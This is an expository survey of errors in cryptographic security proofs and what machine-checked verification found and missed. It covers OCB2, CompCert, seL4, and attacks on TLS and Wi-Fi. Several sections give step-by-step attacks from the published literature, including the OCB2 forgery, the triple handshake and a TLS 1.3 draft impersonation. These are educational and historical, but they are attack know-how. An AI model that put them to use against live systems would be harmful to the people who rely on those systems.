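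The proof missed this attack because it assumed that the whole system had only as many users as the session. For a session with three participants, the reduction simulated only three users, but the attack needs a fourth, whose signing key the intruder uses. When the attacker asks to corrupt that user, the reduction fails because it has not simulated one, so it cannot use the attacker's success to break the encryption or the signatures. The security definition allowed users outside the session, so the proof covered only a special case of its theorem. This is the same kind of argument error as in Thambidurai and Park's proof for Algorithm Z.

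The protocol's weakness closely resembles the one Lowe had found ten years earlier. The encrypted part, {N1}K2, does not include U1's name, so another user can present it as their own. Choo and colleagues suggest adding the sender's name to the encrypted part and deriving the key from the session's messages as well as the nonces, but they did not prove the amended protocol secure.

Their second case is a protocol by Jakobsson and Pointcheval for a low-power client and a server. The client proves its identity by answering a challenge e with d = t − e·x, computed modulo a prime, where x is its secret key and t is a random number for that run. The specification allowed e to be 0. An intruder can send the client e = 0, receive d = t, and use t with its own secret key to answer the server's real challenge. The server then attributes the client's session to the intruder. Requiring e to be greater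 than 0 stops this attack. The protocol had already been corrected once, after Wong and Chan found a flaw in the first version.

The third case was Wong and Chan's own replacement, whose published proof was a sketch with no simulation. The intruder multiplies one of the client's messages by gᵉ, for an e of its choice, and adds e to a later one. The changes cancel out in the server's check, and both sides accept the same key although they have seen different messages. Because their sessions are then not partners, the intruder is allowed to ask for one side's key, which is also the other's. This is the least practical of the four attacks because the intruder does not learn the key without that permission.

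The fourth case is a module by Bellare, Canetti and Krawczyk that adds authentication to the messages of other protocols. A sends B an encrypted one-time key, and B uses it to authenticate a reply. The specification did not require B to erase the key before replying. The attacker in the model may read the working memory of any session except the one under attack. It can therefore pass A's encrypted key to B in a second session, read the key there, and forge the reply in the first. Proofs of other protocols that relied on this module also failed, including one for a password protocol that Boyd and Hitchcock had helped to design.

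An unstated assumption can be smaller than any of these and still allow a forgery. Koblitz and Menezes describe a way to check a batch of RSA signatures with one equation, which tests whether the product of the signatures, raised to the power e, equals the product of the message hashes. The proof assumed that the messages were all different. If e is 3, a forger can multiply one genuine signature by the hash of an unsigned message M′ and add three copies of M′ to the batch, each with the "signature" 1. The batch then passes because both sides of the equation have been multiplied by the cube of that hash.

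### OCB2

Authenticated encryption hides a message and lets the receiver detect tampering. In 2004 Rogaway published OCB2, which does both with little more computation than encryption alone, and ISO standardized it in 2009. OCB2 uses a block cipher such as AES, which reversibly scrambles 128-bit blocks under a key. In *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, Inoue and Minematsu (2018) say that people widely believed OCB2 was secure "thanks to the provable security proofs".

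In what follows, + stands for exclusive-or, so anything added to itself gives zero. Each message has a fresh nonce N, and L = E(N) is secret. Sender and receiver derive masks from L by multiplying in a finite field, where 3·2L = 4L + 2L. For a message of two full blocks, M₁ and M₂, the sender computes

C₁ = 2L + E(2L + M₁)
C₂ = M₂ + E(4L + len)
T = E(3·4L + M₁ + M₂)

where len is a fixed block that encodes the length of the last message block, and T is a tag that the receiver recomputes. A message M of one full block has only a last block, so its ciphertext is M + E(2L + len) and its tag is E(3·2L + M).

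The forgery takes one encrypted message.

1. The attacker obtains the encryption of a two-block message in which M₁ happens to equal len. Its first ciphertext block is C₁ = 2L + E(2L + len).
2. Under the same nonce, the attacker sends the receiver the one-block ciphertext C₁ + len with the tag M₂ + C₂. That tag equals E(4L + len).
3. The receiver decrypts by adding E(2L + len), which leaves the message 2L + len.
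4. The receiver recomputes the tag as E(3·2L + 2L + len). Since 3·2L + 2L = 4L, this is E(4L + len), and the receiver accepts.

This attack succeeds every time, works with any block cipher, and requires only a few exclusive-ors. If the attacker sees the decrypted message, it also learns L and an input-output pair for E, which it can build on to forge any message. Inoue and Minematsu first reported that the attacks left OCB2's privacy intact. Two weeks later Poettering showed that privacy was broken too, and within days of that Iwata had recovered whole plaintexts.

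The two NEC researchers had reopened the 2004 proof for educational purposes and to look for improvements. They noticed a small flaw and at first tried to fix it, since they believed in the design. Minematsu (2018) explains where the flaw lay in *An Analysis of Parallelizable Authenticated Encryption*. OCB2 adds a mask both before and after encryption for every block but the last (XEX), and only before encryption for the last block and the tag (XE). Rogaway proved the combination of XEX and XE secure against attackers who obey two rules: they never ask for decryption in the XE form, and they never use one mask in both forms. He also proved the overall design secure when an ideal component replaces the combination.

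Both of those proofs are sound, but joining them also requires showing that OCB2 follows the rules whatever its attacker does, and the 2004 paper touches on this only briefly. In the forgery, OCB2 uses the mask 2L in the XEX form when the sender encrypts and in the XE form when the receiver decrypts, which breaks the second rule. The paper's definition of a forgery helped to hide this, because whether the attacker had won was determined after the game ended, so the decryption that breaks the rule never took place inside the game.

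Using XEX for the last block too fixes the flaw and makes the proof valid, and it adds only one exclusive-or. OCB1 and OCB3, the versions before and after, keep the masks separate and do not have the flaw. Minematsu lists six outside analyses of the OCB family between 2002 and 2017, none of which found it. In January 2019 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27 (2019), the committee responsible for the standard, announced a "major weakness", and ISO/IEC (2020) dropped OCB2 from the next edition.

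### Ten major flawed proofs

Koblitz and Menezes mention OCB2 in their survey but leave it out of their table of the ten most notable flawed proofs. They say that seven of the ten appeared at Crypto or Eurocrypt, the field's most prestigious conferences, but the table shows only six. The seventh must be Boneh and Franklin's paper on identity-based encryption, which appeared at Crypto but is listed in the table by its 2003 journal version. The delays below are the differences between the table's dates.

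| Subject of the proof | Proof published | Error explained | Delay in years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAEP encryption | 1994 | 2002 | 8 | Weaker result: a loose proof that covers RSA but not every trapdoor permutation |
| Limits on reductions for signatures | 2002 | 2012 | 10 | Weaker result: holds for a restricted class of functions |
| Identity-based encryption | 2003 | 2005 | 2 | Not given |
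| GCM authenticated encryption | 2004 | 2012 | 8 | Proof repaired |
| HMQV key agreement | 2005 | 2007 | 2 | Attack on some versions |
| CBC-MAC and EMAC authentication codes | 2005 and 2006 | 2016 | 11 | CBC-MAC: looser bound. EMAC: proof repaired |
| Triple encryption | 2006 | 2009 | 3 | Not given |
| XLS encryption | 2007 | 2014 | 7 | Completely insecure, withdrawn |
| Tweakable encryption | 2007 | 2015 | 8 | Not given |
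| Building an ideal cipher from a random oracle | 2008 | 2011 | 3 | Weaker result: 14 rounds instead of 6, with a loose reduction |

The median delay between a proof's publication and the report of its error is 7.5 years, or 6.5 if one dates the OAEP error from Shoup's first circulated version instead of the journal article. The flaw in OCB2 lasted 14 years. Both medians probably understate how long such errors last, because they include only errors that somebody has found.

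HMQV shows how a proof can make a protocol less secure. Krawczyk designed it as a provably secure version of an older protocol, MQV, and left out a check on public keys that his proof seemed not to need. MQV's designers had included the check to stop a known attack. The proof was flawed, and some versions of HMQV were vulnerable to that attack. Menezes, who reported this, was one of MQV's designers, but readers can verify the attack themselves.

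In cryptographers' defence, most of these errors did not break the scheme. Of the seven entries with a known outcome, five ended with a correct theorem, though often a weaker one, and two with an attack. The ratio is worse in another of Koblitz and Menezes's lists, which covers flaws found by Mridul Nandi and his coauthors and includes three of the schemes in the table. Of the ten schemes on that list whose outcome they report, four had their proofs fully restored, two kept only a weaker result, and four were open to attack, two of them completely insecure. Koblitz and Menezes advise assuming that an attack exists until someone rules it out. OCB2 shows why, since Inoue and Minematsu at first thought the gap in its proof was harmless.

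Authors and readers sometimes disagree about whether a proof contains an error. In 2006 Bellare published a new proof for NMAC, a close relative of the widely used authentication code HMAC. The reduction relies on a pair of messages that must exist but that nobody could feasibly find. Koblitz and Menezes argued in 2012 that the proof's hardness assumption must then also hold against attackers who are given information they could not feasibly find. By their calculation, this cuts the guarantee for the version based on the hash function SHA-1 from about 2⁶⁰ queries to at most 2³⁰. Bellare replied that proofs with concrete numbers always work this way and that he had not expected readers who did not know it. Both sides accept the theorem but disagree about what it guarantees in practice. Koblitz and Menezes are right that the assumption has to be tested against the same kind of attacker that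 the theorem uses.

### Why reviewers missed them

Koblitz and Menezes first attribute the errors to conference deadlines, which rush both authors and reviewers. The security proof usually goes into an appendix, which reviewers are not expected to read. Journal editors struggle to find referees willing to spend the time, and careful refereeing earns much less recognition than publishing a paper. The proofs are also long and full of notation. Researchers posted fewer than four papers a week to the field's preprint archive in 2002 and about 24 a week (1,251 in total) in 2018.

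The leading cryptographers Bellare and Rogaway had said much the same in 2006, writing that many proofs in cryptography had become "essentially unverifiable" and that the field might be approaching "a crisis of rigor". The paper in which they wrote this, on triple encryption, had an error in its own proof (the seventh entry in the table), which Gaži and Maurer explained three years later.

Koblitz and Menezes's list shows that serious errors passed review at the best conferences and stayed in the literature for years, but not how common such errors are. They chose the ten for their importance and added references to flawed proofs for 35 more protocols or types of protocol, but nobody had counted the sound proofs published over the same years. Estimating a rate would require somebody to recheck a whole group of proofs, sound and flawed alike.

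People found these errors by reading and by working out attacks on paper, without proof tools. Minematsu concluded that the quality of proofs matters, but that active checking by outsiders matters even more. Such checking depends on somebody choosing to reread an old proof, which happened with OCB2 more or less by chance. Much of what these readers caught was the kind of gap that must be filled before a proof assistant accepts a proof: an unproved implication in OAEP, a missing case in the group protocol, and an unverified precondition in OCB2.

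In 2005 Halevi called for software to help cryptographers write and check their proofs, but he also blamed social causes, such as the habit of publishing in conferences instead of journals. Koblitz and Menezes doubted that a "high-tech fix" would cure what they saw as a problem of incentives. In their survey, they considered it still an open question whether computer-aided proofs would take less human effort than well-written paper proofs, or be more reliable.

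## 2005 to 2022: What proving a compiler and a kernel found and left open

CompCert was the first realistic compiler with a machine-checked proof, and seL4 was the first general-purpose operating-system kernel with one. Their histories help compare machine proof with testing and code review, the usual ways of finding faults in software. Years of testing and use have also exposed faults that remained despite the proofs. Because both are programs rather than protocols, and neither had an accepted paper proof beforehand, they cannot show how often mechanization overturns a published argument.

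### What CompCert's theorem states

A compiler translates a program from a language such as C into instructions for a processor. It also rearranges the program to make it run faster, and a mistake in doing so can turn correct source code into a faulty program without warning. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote most of the CompCert compiler in Coq and used Coq to prove that the compiler preserves the meaning of the programs it translates.

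This property is called semantic preservation. According to Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, if CompCert succeeds in compiling a C program, and the program runs without undefined behavior, then the resulting assembly code (a readable form of the processor's instructions) has the same observable behavior as the source. Observable behavior includes the sequence of calls to outside functions, such as those that print output.

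The theorem still holds if CompCert rejects a program, since there is then no compiled code to run wrongly. It does not cover programs with undefined behavior, such as writing past the end of an array, where the C standard allows any result. The standard also leaves some choices to the compiler, such as the order in which to evaluate parts of certain expressions, and the theorem allows any choice that the standard permits.

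Parts of a compiler can go unproved if proved code checks their output. In CompCert, for example, unproved code chooses which values to keep in the processor's registers, its few built-in storage slots, and proved code checks the choice before using it. A proof assistant's kernel similarly checks proofs produced by code that doesn't have to be trusted.

### Random testing of eleven compilers

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). Nobody knows in advance what a random program should print, so they compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs.

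1. Csmith writes a program that ends by printing a checksum, a number calculated from the final values of its variables.
2. Several compilers translate the program, and the researchers run each version.
3. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong, and the majority usually indicates which.

The method works only if the C standard gives each program a single meaning. The programs Csmith generates must therefore avoid 191 kinds of undefined behavior and must not depend on any of the 52 kinds of choice that the standard leaves open.

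Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to 11 development teams. Of these, 202 were in LLVM and 79 were in GCC, the two leading open-source compilers. GCC's developers gave 25 of the GCC bugs the highest priority. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For instance, one version of GCC compiled a test of whether 1 is greater than 255 to return true.

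CompCert was among the 11. Its PowerPC version miscompiled a function that checks whether −1 is at most a value that can only be 0 or 1. The function should have returned 1 but returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the unproved front end, the part that reads the C text and works out what type of number each expression is. Two more bugs came from the formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a 16-bit limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert therefore produced instructions with numbers that were too large, and the assembler, the program that turns assembly code into binary, rejected them. The first six were trusted-base errors, and the other two came from a harmless model error. The researchers also found a handful of crashes.

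Of the compilers tested, only CompCert had no bugs in the middle end, which does most of the optimizing. Leroy responded to the front-end bugs by extending the proof to cover more of C's number conversions. By early 2011 the researchers had tested CompCert for about six CPU-years (one processor running for six years), and its development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find a bug that produced wrong code.

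This is strong evidence for the proof because Yang and colleagues had designed Csmith to find bugs in the middle end. It is weaker evidence for the whole compiler. Csmith's programs contained no floating-point numbers, strings, recursion or dynamic memory allocation, so the tests could not expose errors in how CompCert handles those features.

### The unproved parts of CompCert

Eleven years later, Monniaux and Boulmé examined everything CompCert's guarantee depends on, starting with Coq, which had averaged about one critical bug a year. They thought it very unlikely that such a bug had accidentally led Coq to accept a false theorem about CompCert, because inspection and testing would also have had to miss the resulting bad optimization.

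An extractor converts CompCert's Coq code into OCaml, an ordinary programming language, and the OCaml compiler turns that into an executable. Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no case in which this process had led CompCert to produce wrong code. They found two bugs in the front end that would rarely matter in real programs. In one, two variables had the same name, and CompCert took an array's size from the wrong one, giving the array three bytes instead of four.

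Most of the bugs were at the other end, where the proved part outputs a list of instructions. Unproved OCaml code then expands the ones that are shorthand for several real instructions and prints the result as text. In a version of CompCert for Kalray processors, this code printed the instruction "nand" as "and", which gives the opposite result. In the official version, a mistake in the shorthand for copying a block of memory produced wrong code on four processor families, and neither the assembler nor the linker (which joins the compiled pieces) reported an error.

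Some errors were in the formal descriptions of processors, which the proof takes as given. Each shorthand instruction has a list of the registers it overwrites, and several lists were incomplete. Apparently no wrong code resulted, because CompCert did not keep lasting data in the unlisted registers. But on two processor families, some instructions overwrote the register that holds a function's return address, where execution should continue when the function ends. A common optimization leaves the address in that register throughout a short function. If a developer had added this optimization for those processors, Coq would have accepted the proof and CompCert would have produced faulty programs.

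CompCert's memory model also assumes that requests for more memory always succeed. Real requests can fail, although Monniaux and Boulmé knew of no optimization in CompCert that exploited this assumption. The compiler's output must also work with an unproved assembler, linker and libraries. For some processors, the company AbsInt sells a tool that compares the final binary with CompCert's output.

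None of the problems that Monniaux and Boulmé found was in CompCert's verified parts. They criticize academic researchers for concentrating on axioms and extraction, which had caused no known bugs. They recommend systematically testing the printing code and comparing the formal processor descriptions with real hardware. On their evidence, a perfect proof checker would not have prevented any of CompCert's known bugs. Similar faults just outside the verified parts turned up later in verified distributed systems and cryptographic libraries.

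Users of a verified compiler can limit their reliance on its unproved parts. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control system whose developers compile its code with CompCert and strictly avoid the compiler's unproved extensions.

### Refinement in seL4

An operating system's kernel has unlimited access to the hardware, so a fault in it can undermine every other program. A microkernel such as seL4 keeps this privileged part small and leaves file systems and device drivers to ordinary programs. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) describe using the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to prove that the kernel's C code follows its specification.

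They worked with three descriptions of the kernel, which differ in detail. The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how.

- The abstract specification describes what the kernel does. Its scheduler picks any task that is ready to run, or lets the processor idle.
- The executable model describes how. Its scheduler searches the queues of waiting tasks from the highest priority to the lowest and takes the first task that is ready. The team wrote a prototype in the language Haskell, and a program translated it into Isabelle.
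- The C code does the same with pointers and linked lists. Programmers wrote it by hand to make it fast.

The proof shows that each description refines the one above it, meaning that it does only what the one above allows. Let s be a state of the more detailed system and σ a state of the more abstract one, and let R(s, σ) mean that the two states correspond. The team had to show that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the detailed system can move from s to s′, the abstract system can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. If the two systems start in corresponding states, the abstract system can then match each step of the detailed one, so every run of the detailed system corresponds to a run that the abstract one allows.

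The team first proved that the executable model refines the abstract specification, and then that the C code refines the executable model. Together, these results mean that the C code refines the abstract specification. A proof that a kernel operation always has a certain effect can therefore usually be done on the much simpler specification, and the result carries over to the code. The proof covers any behavior by user programs, including deliberately sending the kernel malformed requests. It also establishes that the kernel never crashes, enters an infinite loop or uses an invalid pointer, provided that the proof's assumptions hold.

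In the first stage, about 80% of the effort went into invariants, which are facts about the kernel's data that every operation must preserve. The rest went into comparing the two descriptions. The team proved more than 150 invariants, including one that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type.

### Defects and costs

By the time the code-level proof began, students had used the kernel in several projects and programmers were adapting it to another type of processor. This work had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the proof uncovered another 144.

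The design-level proof had already led to about 300 changes to the abstract specification and 200 to the executable model. Roughly half of these changes, about 250, fixed bugs, and the rest made the proof easier. In slides from the same year, NICTA (2009), the laboratory where the team worked, gave rounded counts of 150 bugs in the specification and 150 in the design.

The two stages found different kinds of mistake. The design-level proof exposed missing checks on user input, side effects that broke an invariant halfway through an operation, and unjustified assumptions about what held at a given point. By the second stage the algorithms were sound, and the defects were mainly typos, misreadings of the specification and code that programmers had forgotten to update. One piece of code tested for "no interrupt" by comparing with zero, but the hardware signals it with 255. Many of these small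 mistakes could crash the kernel or open a security hole.

The ratio of 144 to 16 overstates the advantage of proof over testing. The testing consisted of student projects and a port rather than a thorough campaign, and the count excludes any bugs found by testing after verification began. A better indication of the advantage is that the proof still exposed many simple typing errors in the executable model, which the team had tested relatively well.

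The kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code. Its proof ran to 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, of which 11 went on seL4 itself and 9 on reusable tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years. Klein and colleagues compare their costs favorably with those of conventional security certification, but the project's estimates of certification costs differ by a factor of ten. The 2009 paper gives $87 million for a kernel of this size, and *Proof Statistics*, a page by Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives $8.7 million.

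Changing a verified kernel also takes a lot of work. A feature that sped up replies between programs altered less than 5% of the code, but the new proof took about one person-year, 17% of the original effort. Heiser, who leads the kernel's design, writes in *seL4* (2026) that verification effort grows with the square of the specification's size, and that the proofs have grown to well over a million lines.

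### The assumptions of 2009

The 2009 theorem assumed the correctness of the C compiler, the assembly code, 1,200 lines of C that start the kernel, the management of caches (small, fast copies of memory inside the processor), and the hardware. The team relied on testing for the cache operations and argued only informally that the kernel's view of its own memory stays consistent while the hardware translates addresses.

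The team later removed the compiler from this list for some processors. It kept using GCC and checked the output, rather than switching to CompCert. Heiser, whom Monniaux and Boulmé quote, objected that CompCert's proof uses a different logic and might make different assumptions about C. Two valid proofs could then fail to fit together, as in OCB2. The check on GCC's output, called translation validation, uses a separate set of tools to prove that the binary has the same meaning as the C code has in the Isabelle proof. A compiler bug that changes the kernel's behavior would make the check fail. In *seL4 on RISC-V Verified to Binary Code* (2021), Heiser announced that RISC-V had become the first 64-bit architecture with such a proof. The check relies partly on automatic solvers, which the seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* acknowledges give less assurance than Isabelle.

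The 2009 proof also left open whether the specification itself was secure. Researchers have since proved that it enforces integrity and confidentiality, so programs can neither change data nor learn it without permission. The specification may still lack other properties that users expect.

The other assumptions remain. The kernel's assembly code (about 340 lines on Arm) and start-up code are still unproved. The proofs also assume that any device with direct access to memory behaves correctly, since a faulty one could overwrite the kernel.

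The confidentiality proof covers information that passes through the kernel's stored data but not through timing. When two programs take turns on one processor, the first can use memory in a pattern that depends on a secret, which changes what is left in the cache. The second can then infer part of the secret by timing its own memory accesses, even though the kernel has passed no data between them. The theorem cannot exclude this because the processor specifications used in the proofs describe what instructions do, not how long they take. An operating system could clear the caches and other hidden state at each switch, but some x86 and Arm processors have no instruction for clearing all of it.

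### Verified configurations in 2026

seL4 is verified only in particular versions on particular processors. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with Heiser's announcement and later news from Proofcraft (2026), a company founded by leaders of the seL4 verification. "Fast path" means an optimized route for common messages between programs. MCS is a version of seL4 that limits each task's processor time so that critical and less critical tasks can share a machine.

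| Configuration | C code matches specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary matches C code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm, Sabre Lite board | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm, other listed boards | Yes | Not listed | Not listed |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, complete since August 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes, fast path in progress | Yes | Yes, since 2021 |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Yes, since June 2026 | Not listed | Not listed |
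| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | Not listed | Not listed |

All of these proofs are for a single processor core. They do not cover products that run seL4 on several cores or with other settings.

The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (2026) lists fixes for several issues that the MCS proofs had uncovered, and for a potential kernel crash on 32-bit Arm, the architecture with the most complete proofs. A program could request cache maintenance on memory that was no longer in use at that address. The kernel did not check for this, and the operation caused a fault inside the kernel. The proofs had assumed that cache operations never affect the kernel's behavior, which is true only when the kernel uses them correctly. Four months earlier, Heiser had written that verification rules out kernel crashes. That is correct under the proofs' assumptions, one of which was false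 in this case.

Bugs in unproved configurations have lasted much longer. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 14.0.0 Release* (2025) describes a fix for a crash that had affected every version from 4.0.0 to 13.0.0 on x86 processors with hardware support for virtual machines. For release 17.0.0, developers audited the unproved configurations and the code in proved configurations that the proofs don't cover. The Foundation's *seL4 News* credits the AI company Anthropic with reporting a number of the issues fixed, some of them relevant to security.

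## 2005 to 2025: Attacks on TLS and Wi-Fi after they had been proved secure

The CompCert and seL4 teams wrote their software to be proved correct. Engineers standardized TLS, which secures web traffic, and WPA2, for many years the standard protection for Wi-Fi, before most of the proofs about them were written. Few of those proofs contained a false step. The attacks used features that the proofs had left out, and tools found the attacks only after someone had added those features to the model.

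### What the proofs of TLS 1.2 covered

A TLS connection starts with a handshake. In version 1.2, the client (usually a browser) sends a nonce and a list of the algorithms it supports. The server replies with its own nonce, its choice of algorithms, a session identifier and its certificate, a signed statement linking its name to a public key. The two sides then agree on a secret, pms. In RSA mode, the client picks pms and encrypts it with the server's public key. In Diffie-Hellman mode, the server sends P = gᵇ mod p and signs it, the client sends gᵃ mod p, and both compute pms = gᵃᵇ mod p. They derive a master secret from pms and the nonces, then derive the connection's keys from the master secret. If the server asks, the client also sends a certificate and signs the messages so far. Finally, each side sends a Finished message, a code computed from the master secret and all the earlier messages,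 which lets the other side detect any tampering.

In 2012 Jager and colleagues published a proof of the Diffie-Hellman mode of TLS 1.2 for connections where both sides have certificates. They had to change the security goal because TLS 1.2 cannot meet the usual one, which is that the session key looks random to the attacker. TLS 1.2 encrypts the Finished messages of the handshake with that key, so an attacker can test a candidate key by trying to decrypt one of them. The new goal covers the handshake and the encryption of data together. No party may accept a connection without a matching partner, and the attacker must not learn anything about the data sent. In 2013 Krawczyk, Paterson and Wee extended such results to RSA mode and to the normal case on the web, where only the server has a certificate.

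These theorems describe full handshakes that use one set of algorithms. Real TLS has three further features that matter here.

- Resumption lets a returning client skip the public-key steps. Both sides reuse the stored master secret with new nonces, in an abbreviated handshake without certificates.
- Renegotiation is a new handshake inside an existing connection. A server may start one when a user opens a page that requires a client certificate.
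- Servers use the same long-term key with many combinations of algorithms. OpenSSL, a widely used TLS library, supported more than a hundred combinations according to Bhargavan, Fournet and Kohlweiss (2016), in *miTLS*.

The 2015 Logjam attack exploited servers' use of the same signing key for different modes. Some servers still supported the deliberately weak 512-bit Diffie-Hellman that the United States had once required for exported software. An attacker altered the client's first message so that the server believed the client wanted this weak mode. The server then signed a 512-bit prime, and the client accepted it as the server's ordinary choice because the signature does not cover the name of the chosen mode. The attacker could then compute the secret exponent and read the connection. Researchers found Logjam after the paper proofs, but it contradicts none of them. It reveals a model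 error, since the proofs treated each mode as if it had its own keys.

### The triple handshake

Renegotiation had already allowed an attack in 2009. An attacker could open a connection to a server, send a request, and then forward a victim's handshake to the server as a renegotiation. The server attributed the earlier request to the victim. The fix required each renegotiation to repeat the Finished values of the previous handshake on that connection. A victim who had just connected did not have those values, so the forwarded handshake would fail.

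In 2014 Bhargavan, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *Triple Handshakes and Cookie Cutters*, got around this fix by inserting a session resumption. The attack involves a client C, an honest server S, and a malicious server M that C visits willingly, much as A contacts the intruder in Lowe's attack. In RSA mode it works as follows.

1. C connects to M while M connects to S. M passes the nonces and the session identifier from each side to the other. C encrypts pms with M's public key, and M decrypts it and encrypts it again with the public key of S. Both connections now have the same master secret, which M knows. Their Finished messages still differ, because C saw M's certificate and M saw the certificate of S.
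2. C resumes its session with M on a new connection, and M resumes its session with S. M forwards every message unchanged. An abbreviated handshake contains no certificates, so this time the Finished messages are identical too.
3. M sends S a request that requires a client certificate. S starts a renegotiation, and M forwards all its messages between S and C. The Finished values that each side repeats are the ones from step 2, so they match. C signs with its certificate and S accepts it.

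M does not learn the new keys, but S may now treat what M sent earlier on the same connection as coming from C. M could, for example, submit a form in C's name.

Step 1 is easy in RSA mode because only the client contributes to pms. In Diffie-Hellman mode, M replaces the prime p with p′ = P(P − 1), where P is the public value of S, and signs p′ with its own key. For any exponent a > 0, Pᵃ − P is divisible by both P and P − 1, so C computes Pᵃ mod p′ = P. M then sends g to S in place of C's public value, and S computes gᵇ mod p, which is also P. C and S now share the secret P, which S had sent in the clear. C could notice that p′ is not prime, but no mainstream TLS software ran a full primality test because it took too long.

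The attack works only if the client uses the same certificate with M and S and accepts a change of server in the middle of a connection. The vast majority of clients the researchers tested silently accepted this change.

The attack requires both resumption and renegotiation, and most of the existing proofs ignored both. One covered resumption but not renegotiation, and another the reverse. The proof for the verified implementation miTLS covered both but left it to the application to handle a change of identity correctly. All of these theorems remained true. The proofs that omitted either feature had an error in their model. The miTLS theorem had explicit limits, and applications relied on more than it guaranteed.

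### How a failed proof led to the attack

A group at Microsoft Research and the French institute INRIA had been writing TLS code for verification since 2008. The first version of the code had about 4,000 lines, and the researchers extracted a symbolic model from it for the automatic tool ProVerif. Checking one protocol version with one set of algorithms took 3.5 hours and 4.5 GB of memory, and checking the other modes was infeasible. ProVerif found known attacks on older versions of the protocol but missed both the 2009 renegotiation attack and the triple handshake attack, because the model did not fully represent renegotiation.

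For the next version, published in 2013 and later called miTLS, the researchers annotated each function with logical formulas that a program could check separately. Verifying about 5,000 lines now took less than 20 minutes, and the code included resumption and renegotiation. They then added the known protections against forwarded logins and tried to prove that applications using miTLS were safe from this attack. They report that they "failed" and found counterexamples instead. *MITM Attacks on Client Authentication after Resumption* (Bhargavan 2014), which first announced the attacks publicly, also traces them to an attempt to prove a TLS implementation secure.

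An attempt at a machine-checked proof exposed what the earlier paper proofs had left out, before any outside attacker was known to have used it. When that proof failed, researchers worked out the attack themselves. Members of the team later modelled resumption and renegotiation in ProVerif, which reconstructed the triple handshake attack automatically.

The researchers fixed the flaw by deriving the master secret from pms and a hash of the handshake messages, instead of from pms and the nonces alone. The hash covers the certificates, so M can no longer give its two connections the same master secret. Like Lowe's repair, this ties the secret to the parties' identities. The IETF, which standardizes TLS, adopted the change.

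The attack did limited practical damage. Adam Langley wrote on his blog ImperialViolet (2014) that the TLS handshake had always hashed too little information, but that people should not panic. The attack mattered mainly to the few sites that used client certificates with renegotiation, and to login protocols that rely on a TLS connection having a unique identifier.

*Proving the TLS Handshake Secure*, from the same year, addressed the gap in the theory. It covers negotiation, resumption and renegotiation in a 3,600-line executable model of the miTLS handshake. The argument includes a 3,000-line EasyCrypt proof about the master secret in RSA mode. That proof also assumes that ciphertexts are hard to re-randomize (turn into fresh ciphertexts of the same message).

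The miTLS researchers also used their verified code to test other TLS libraries. They found dozens of bugs in how these libraries tracked handshake stages, four of them exploitable in real attacks. In one attack, FREAK, a client that had asked for ordinary RSA accepted a weak 512-bit RSA key. FREAK is an implementation gap because accepting such keys was never part of the standard.

### Analysing TLS 1.3 before its release

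The IETF working group began drafting TLS 1.3 in 2014 and invited researchers to analyse the protocol before release. Bhargavan (2025), in *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*, lists eleven papers on eight successive drafts, many with paper proofs and some with machine-checked ones.

In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) modelled draft 10 in Tamarin, a symbolic tool that can reason about any number of simultaneous connections. They proved that the draft met its goals for authentication and key secrecy. They then added a feature that the working group was considering, which let a server ask for a client's certificate after the handshake, and found an attack.

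1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects to Bob. Each connection produces a pre-shared key for later resumption, and the two keys differ.
2. Alice resumes her session with Charlie, who resumes his own with Bob and reuses Alice's nonce. Charlie passes Bob's nonce to Alice and recomputes the Finished messages with the right key for each connection.
3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires a certificate, and forwards Bob's demand to Alice. She signs a hash of the handshake messages that excludes the Finished messages, so the hash is the same on both connections. Charlie forwards her signature, and Bob accepts him as Alice.

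Draft 11 included the Finished messages in the signed data. Somebody had already proposed this change, but the working group had not known it was necessary. The tool revealed the design flaw before any attacker found it and before anyone had proved the new feature secure, so the flaw did not contradict any theorem.

The miTLS team found that draft 10 also allowed a downgrade attack. An attacker could make a client and server that both supported version 1.3 fall back to 1.2, where the server's signature covers fewer messages, and then tamper with the messages it doesn't cover, as in Logjam. The working group fixed this by having the server encode the highest version it supports in part of its nonce. The 1.2 signature covers the nonce, so the client can detect the interference.

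Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi studied such interactions in their 2017 analysis of TLS 1.3 draft 18. They used ProVerif to examine TLS 1.3 running alongside TLS 1.2, with an attacker who could break weak algorithms, and CryptoVerif to prove security in the computational model. They also developed a reference implementation. They found an unknown key-share attack, in which two parties share a key but disagree about whom they share it with. They treated resumption as a separate protocol whose pre-shared key is secret from the start, and joined it to the full handshake with a hand-written argument. Such steps deserve attention because OCB2's proof contained a faulty join, although nobody has reported an error in this one.

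Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (2017), avoided the hand-written join by putting all the handshake modes of draft 21 into one Tamarin model. They proved six of the eight security properties the standard requires, including the secrecy of session keys and, with a qualification, authentication. They left out identity protection. They also did not truly cover downgrades, because their model assumed perfect cryptography and included no older versions of TLS. Bhargavan, Blanchet and Kobeissi had covered downgrades but not client authentication after the handshake, which the Tamarin analysis did cover.

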